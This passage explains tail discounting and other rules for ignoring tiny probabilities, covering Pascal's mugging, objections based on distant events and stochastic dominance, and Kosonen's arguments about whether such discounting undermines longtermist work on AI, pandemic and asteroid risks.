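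When outcomes are bad, following the rule leads to recklessness about harm. With a threshold of 0.01, someone following it would prefer a 0.0099 chance of 10⁸⁰ miserable lives to a 0.0101 chance of one, which Beckstead and Thomas regard as untenable. The rule also doesn't eliminate long shots. Someone following it would still accept the devil's swaps until the probability neared the threshold, and a gamble just above the threshold hardly seems more sensible than one just below it. A vague threshold might soften these results, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

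### The mugger and the distant galaxy

Because tail discounting trims final outcomes, what it ignores depends on what else might happen. Kosonen points out that this can bring back Pascal's mugger. Suppose t is 0.001, and Pascal already thinks he has a 0.002 chance of an afterlife with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Trimming removes only half of this chance, so the afterlife is a normal outcome. The mugger now offers as many days again, with his usual chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion. This extra probability enters at the top of Pascal's list. The ignored slice stays the same size, so an equal amount of probability moves out of it and into the part that counts. The gain is about

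1/(10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days = 100 days

The wallet is worth one day, so Pascal hands it over. If he had put the chance of the afterlife at 0.0005, the afterlife would have been an extreme outcome, and he would have ignored the mugger's addition and kept his money. His decision depends on his religious views, even though the mugger has no influence over the afterlife.

Raising the offer doesn't help the mugger any further. If he promises 10³⁰ days, the extra days all lie within the ignored slice, and a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of the afterlife still moves into the counted part. The gain stays at 100 days, whereas an expected utility maximizer would value the new offer at 10¹⁴ days. In general, a tiny added chance m is worth at most about m times the difference in value between the best normal outcome and what Pascal would otherwise get, so the mugger can do better only by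 making himself more believable.

Beckstead and Thomas give a more dramatic case. Suppose t is 0.01 and we can choose between two projects. Project D has one chance in a quadrillion of creating a million good lives. Project E has a 0.01 chance of creating 10¹⁸ good lives, a trillion times as many with ten trillion times the probability. Considered alone, both chances fall within the ignored slice, and E easily wins the tie-breaker. But suppose that a million people will also live in a distant galaxy that we cannot affect, in exactly the state in which E would succeed.

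| | Probability 0.01 | Probability 10⁻¹⁵ | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Total with D | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Total with E | 1 million + 10¹⁸ | 0 | 0 |

With E, the chance that anyone exists is exactly 0.01, and trimming removes all of it. With D, the chance is very slightly higher, so trimming leaves a small part of it, and tail discounting now prefers D. Beckstead and Thomas allow that some dependence on distant events may be acceptable, but not dependence this strong.

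Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) raises a similar objection to anti-fanatical theories in general, whose rankings can depend even on what happened in ancient Egypt. One response draws on Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, which shows that stochastic dominance conflicts with separability, the principle that parts of the world we can't affect shouldn't change our rankings. The example is a St. Petersburg game that pays in happy lives, and a worse version that pays one life fewer in every outcome. By separability, two copies of the original, one here and one far away, are better than two copies of the worse version. But an extra coin can correlate the worse games so that both pairs yield the same totals with the same probabilities, which makes them equally good by stochastic dominance.

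Everyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore sometimes let distant events matter. This weakens the objection only partly, because Russell's conflict involves infinitely many outcomes, while the case of D and E involves only three states. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) defends the argument from distant events against Russell's objections and related ones by Zachary Goodsell.

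### Trimming differences instead of outcomes

Kosonen describes a variant, baseline tail discounting, that removes the dependence on background. For each state of the world, the agent calculates how much better or worse an option makes things than doing nothing. She orders these differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain and trims both ends as before. If Pascal gives in to the mugger, he loses one day in almost every state and gains a vast amount only in states whose total probability is negligible, so he refuses whatever he believes about the afterlife. The distant galaxy no longer affects the choice either, because its population is the same whether or not we act, so E beats D again.

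The variant avoids the money pump if the agent's baseline is the B mixture she already holds. Compared with the B mixture, the A mixture pays a million dollars more in one case of negligible probability and a dollar less in another. Trimming removes both cases, and the A mixture wins the tie-breaker, so she has no reason to pay the trader. But if she starts without the B mixture and the trader offers it to her, she does pay, so her ranking of the same prospects depends on what she starts with.

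A more general cost follows from Wilkinson's result, as Kosonen explains it, that any view that rejects fanaticism must violate either separability or stochastic dominance. Baseline tail discounting ignores the background, so it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance. A version of an argument Kosonen takes from Russell shows how. Suppose t is 0.01, Safe creates one life for certain, and Risky creates 101 lives with probability 0.01. Another planet will be empty in the state where Risky would succeed. Otherwise it will have between 1 and 100 inhabitants, each number with probability 0.0099.

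| | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.0099 for each k from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Other planet | 0 | k |
| Total with Safe | 1 | k + 1 |
| Total with Risky | 101 | k |

Both options give a 0.0099 chance of each total from 2 to 100. Safe gives a 0.01 chance of a total of 1 and a 0.0099 chance of 101, while Risky gives a 0.0099 chance of 1 and a 0.01 chance of 101. Risky therefore stochastically dominates Safe. Baseline tail discounting still ranks Safe higher, because it compares a sure gain of one life with a chance of 101 that is small enough to ignore. Ordinary tail discounting, which applies to the totals, ranks Risky higher, with a trimmed value of 51.005 against 50.995 for Safe. But it would rank Safe higher if the other planet did not exist.

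Baseline tail discounting keeps statewise dominance in cases with finitely many outcomes, since subtracting the same baseline from two options in each state can't reverse which is better there. But if the number of good lives is what matters, it is hard to justify choosing Safe when Risky gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given total. Defenders of baseline tail discounting could reply that an agent should care about the difference she makes, not the total.

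More recent work suggests that no repair will satisfy every intuition against fanaticism. Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti-fanaticism*, argues that these intuitions, in their full generality, conflict with three plausible principles: acyclicity, a minimal form of dominance, and the claim that there is no best or worst possible outcome. Ordinary tail discounting is compatible with all three, at least when prospects have finitely many outcomes, so it must give a fanatical-looking verdict in some cases, as it does when Pascal pays the mugger. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney offers committed anti-fanatics his own rule, quantile discounting, but thinks they would do better to accept incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

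Others still find fanaticism harder to accept. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) grants that people reason badly about small probabilities, but finds that his opposition to fanaticism grows stronger on reflection. Kowalczyk (*Saving Fanaticism*) defends a fanaticism limited to rescue cases and argues that it is compatible with some forms of small-probability discounting.

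## Whether tail discounting undermines work on existential risk

Existential risks threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example by causing extinction. Many people who work on reducing them accept longtermism, which Kosonen formulates as the view that, in the most important decisions, our expected influence on the world's value lies mainly in far-future consequences. The usual argument multiplies a small change in the chance of catastrophe by the enormous number of people who might live if humanity survives. Critics object that the same reasoning leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

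Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* turns this objection into a dialogue. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal, who maximizes expected utility, that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that could wipe out humanity within two years. The brewery that supplies the pub also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. He gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the brewery story, if the plague is real, one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. But the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, long enough for ten quadrillion people to live, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out before then. The pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation,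 so he buys it.

The stranger then warns him that every action has some tiny chance of affecting humanity's survival. Even his choice of shop matters, because one route might make him slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war.

*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) rejects three arguments for dismissing work on existential risk on the grounds that tiny probabilities should be ignored, the same reason someone might hope to use for refusing the stranger in Pascal's mugging. The arguments differ over which probability is supposed to be negligible: the probability of the catastrophe, of a very large future, or of one person making a difference.

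### Low risks

Most published estimates of existential risk are far above any threshold that defenders of discounting have proposed. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk over the next 100 years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience's mean estimate before that event, held at Harvard, was 50.5%, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

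The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert forecasts from May and June 2026 of the chance that AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are opinions, and they don't measure the chance of extinction, but even 2% is 200 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

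Some individual risks are much smaller. Kosonen uses an estimate of 1 in 15 billion for extinction from an asteroid in the next 100 years, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but above Monton's. Someone using naive discounting could ignore this risk. Under tail discounting, whether they can ignore it depends on the total probability of extinction and everything worse, because extinction is about equally bad whether an asteroid or an AI system causes it.

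Kosonen argues that extinction can therefore be a normal outcome even if its own probability is negligible. She thinks better and worse futures are both likely enough for this, since technology might improve lives, but human and animal suffering might outweigh everything good. Suppose t is 1% and extinction has a value of zero.

| | Worse future (−10) | Extinction (0) | Earth-bound future (+10) | Vast future |
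|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trimming | 5% | 0.5% | 94% | 0.5% |
| After trimming | 4% | 0.5% | 93.5% | 0 |
| After trimming, with less extinction risk | 4% | 0.4% | 93.6% | 0 |

The trimmed value is (−0.4 + 9.35)/0.98, or about 9.13. If a project moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from extinction to the Earth-bound future, the trimmed value rises to about 9.14. The agent counts the improvement even though the probability of extinction was only half the threshold.

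Now suppose the worse future has a probability of only 0.3% and the Earth-bound future 98.7%. The chance of extinction or something worse is then 0.8%, so extinction falls in the left tail. The trimmed value is 10 with or without the project, so the agent would choose the project only on a tie-breaker. If the project made the Earth-bound future even slightly worse, say 9.999 instead of 10, the agent would reject it.

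The low risks argument therefore works against tail discounting only if the combined probability of extinction and all worse futures is below t. If t is 1 in 10,000 and the risk of extinction is only 1%, extinction is a normal outcome, whatever the chance of a worse future.

This result also supports the argument of the stranger in the pub. Suppose extinction is normal for Pascal, and the best future he counts contains 10 trillion people. A one-in-a-quadrillion reduction in the chance of extinction is then worth about 0.01 lives to him. Giving £2 to a malaria charity instead would save less than 0.001 lives, so he should still buy the pint. A defender of discounting may see this as a reason to prefer a different rule, since discounting was meant to avoid such decisions.

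### A small future

Tail discounting may ignore the futures that would make preventing extinction so valuable, even if it doesn't ignore extinction itself. In those futures, humanity might settle other planets or create huge numbers of digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. If futures at least this good have a total probability below t, tail discounting ignores them.

To see whether the remaining futures are large enough, Kosonen considers a donor with $10,000. At the 2020 price of a little over $4,000 per life, the donor could save 2.5 lives by paying for bednets against malaria. Longtermism is true in this choice, on Kosonen's test, if a gift to reduce existential risk would add more than 2.5 expected lives after the next 100 years. For AI, she assumes a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and she assumes that $1 billion of safety work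 would remove 1% of that risk. The donor's share of the reduction is

0.001 × 0.01 × $10,000/$1 billion = 1 in 10 billion

so the future must contain at least 25 billion people in expectation. With a constant population of 11 billion and 80-year lives, that many people would live in 182 years. Because the first century doesn't count, and humanity might not survive it, the expected lifespan of humanity has to be about 265 years. A constant extinction risk of 0.38% a year gives this figure. Ord's 1 in 6 per century works out at only 0.18% a year.

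| | AI | Pandemics | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed risk over 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 15 billion |
| Assumed effect of spending | $1 billion removes 1% | $250 billion removes 1% | $1.2 billion removes 5% |
| Reduction from $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 33,000 trillion |
| Future lives needed | 25 billion | 125 trillion | 83,000 trillion |
| Expected human lifespan needed | 265 years | 900,000 years | 600 million years |

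If humanity faced only natural extinction risks, its expected lifespan would be at least 87,000 years, which is long enough to justify work on AI safety but not on pandemic prevention. A million years, roughly the average for hominin species, would be long enough to justify both. Justifying asteroid detection would take more than half of the billion years that the Earth should stay habitable.

Trimming hardly affects the AI case. At a constant risk of 0.38% a year, Buffon's threshold removes only futures that last longer than about 2,400 years, which shortens the expected lifespan by less than a year. Kosonen also thinks it overconfident to treat the probability of space settlement and digital minds as negligible, since nobody knows of a physical reason they would be impossible.

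Kosonen's estimate of the cost of saving a life has held up well. She used figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives an average of $5,500 per life for bednets in 2022–2024, or 1.8 lives for $10,000. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that should avert about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each, or 2.4 lives for $10,000. Her 0.1% for AI risk was deliberately low, since a 2018 survey had already found a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and the 2023 and 2026 figures are no reason to lower it.

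The assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk is much less secure. It is a judgement by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, not a measurement. If the effect were a thousand times smaller, the donor would need a future with 25 trillion people, which would take about 180,000 years.

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, raises a different difficulty, which doesn't depend on discounting at all. If existential risk is high and stays high, preventing a catastrophe now preserves only a short future, because another catastrophe will probably follow. Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

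v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, while at 0.1% it is worth almost a thousand. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v at any level of risk, where v is the value of one century, so even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. When the risk is higher, the same fraction removes more of it but saves a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

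We can apply this to Kosonen's donor. With her population figures, a century contains 13.75 billion lives. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the later centuries are worth 55 billion lives, so a 1-in-10-billion reduction adds 5.5 lives, about twice as many as the bednets save. At 50% per century, the later centuries are worth only 13.75 billion lives and the reduction adds 1.4, so the bednets save more. AI safety can therefore still save more lives than bednets when the constant risk is fairly high, but not many more. A larger AI risk would strengthen the case for AI safety if $1 billion still removed 1% of that risk, because the donor's absolute reduction would also be larger.

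Longtermists who think the risk is high now can reply that it will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and argues that the evidence for it is weak. But longtermists don't have to be confident that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Even a 1% chance of surviving that long would add about 1,400 trillion lives in expectation, enough to justify work on AI safety and pandemic prevention but not on asteroid detection. Tail discounting would keep almost all of this value at Buffon's threshold, but none of it if t were above 1%.

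### No difference

The last argument is that a donor has only a tiny chance of making a difference, however likely the catastrophe is and however long the future may be. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the three arguments. An agent with Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold might well ignore a 1-in-10-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. The donor's chance of preventing an asteroid catastrophe is below even Monton's threshold.

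Ordinary tail discounting doesn't support this argument, because it ignores extreme final outcomes, not unlikely differences that a person makes. The argument works only with a rule that ignores such differences, and Kosonen concentrates on state discounting. The agent distinguishes three states: the catastrophe happens whatever she does, it happens unless she donates, or it doesn't happen whatever she does. She then ignores the second state because it is so unlikely. Kosonen objects that this grouping is arbitrary, and that grouping states by their utilities instead could split the second state into parts so unlikely that the agent would ignore them all, even if her total chance of making a difference were high.

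Baseline tail discounting avoids this problem because it trims the differences an option makes, however finely the agent describes them. A gift to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of changing anything, and trimming removes that chance. In Kosonen's simplified version, a gift to the bednet charity saves about two lives for certain, so the rule favors it. Baseline tail discounting therefore gives critics of work on existential risk a better argument than state discounting does, although it sometimes violates stochastic dominance.

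Kosonen's more general reply applies to both rules. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and using one has a small cost. For example, with a million systems, each with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.995% if all the operators launch. But an operator with Buffon's threshold ignores her own chance of success and considers only the cost. If all the operators reason this way, nobody launches and the asteroid hits, even though they all share the same altruistic aim.

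The same thing can happen under ordinary tail discounting if every operator is sure that nobody else will launch. Survival then has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and falls among the very best outcomes, which tail discounting ignores. But if an operator thinks there is an even chance that all the others will launch, survival and extinction are both normal outcomes. Her small contribution then counts, and she launches if the cost is low enough.

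To avoid the disaster, discounters could accept what Kosonen calls collective difference-making, which requires an agent to consider other people's choices and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. People who work on AI safety plausibly do have such a chance together, so discounting no longer gives the donor a reason to ignore AI safety. If discounters reject collective difference-making, their rule leads to avoidable disasters, which makes discounting implausible. Kosonen concludes that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism in either case.

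Whether the group's chance is large enough depends on the threshold. On Kosonen's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold (1 in 144,768) and Monton's, but below Buffon's. If the effect is proportional to spending, it takes about $10 billion to reach Buffon's threshold, $700 million to reach Condorcet's, and five cents to reach Monton's. If the risk is 5% instead of 0.1%, the first billion dollars reduces it by 1 in 2,000, which is above all three thresholds.

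The same method gives smaller reductions for other risks. Spending the full $250 billion on pandemics reduces extinction risk by about 1 in 2 million, and spending the full $1.2 billion on asteroids reduces it by 1 in 300 billion. Both reductions are below Condorcet's threshold. Kosonen accepts that there may be existential risks we can't affect even by acting together, and that discounting might therefore change what longtermists should work on.

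It is also unclear who belongs to the group. If only people alive now count, the same problem could arise between us and future generations. If everyone in the universe counts, the group may be so large that its members can hardly ever discount anything, and what the donor should do depends on choices in distant galaxies. The principle at least distinguishes asteroid defence from Pascal's mugging. The defence systems succeed or fail independently, so their chances add up. If many people paid the mugger, they would all be relying on the same man's magic powers, so their combined chance would be no greater than one person's.

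Collective difference-making also needs a justification. Kosonen suggests several, including rule-consequentialism, on which people should follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best results, and evidential decision theory, on which an agent may treat her choice as evidence of what similar people will do. But a consequentialist who judges each act by its own effects has no obvious reason to care about the group's chance of making a difference, because she can choose only her own act.

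Such a consequentialist may prefer to reject collective difference-making and accept the occasional disaster. This has a serious drawback, since she can no longer say that voting is worthwhile because one vote has a tiny chance of benefiting millions of people. She could support a law that makes all the operators launch, but her own chance of getting it passed may be negligible too. These are good reasons to doubt baseline tail discounting, but they do not show that someone who still accepts the rule should give to AI safety. Rejecting collective difference-making therefore protects longtermism only if the resulting disasters persuade her to stop discounting differences altogether.
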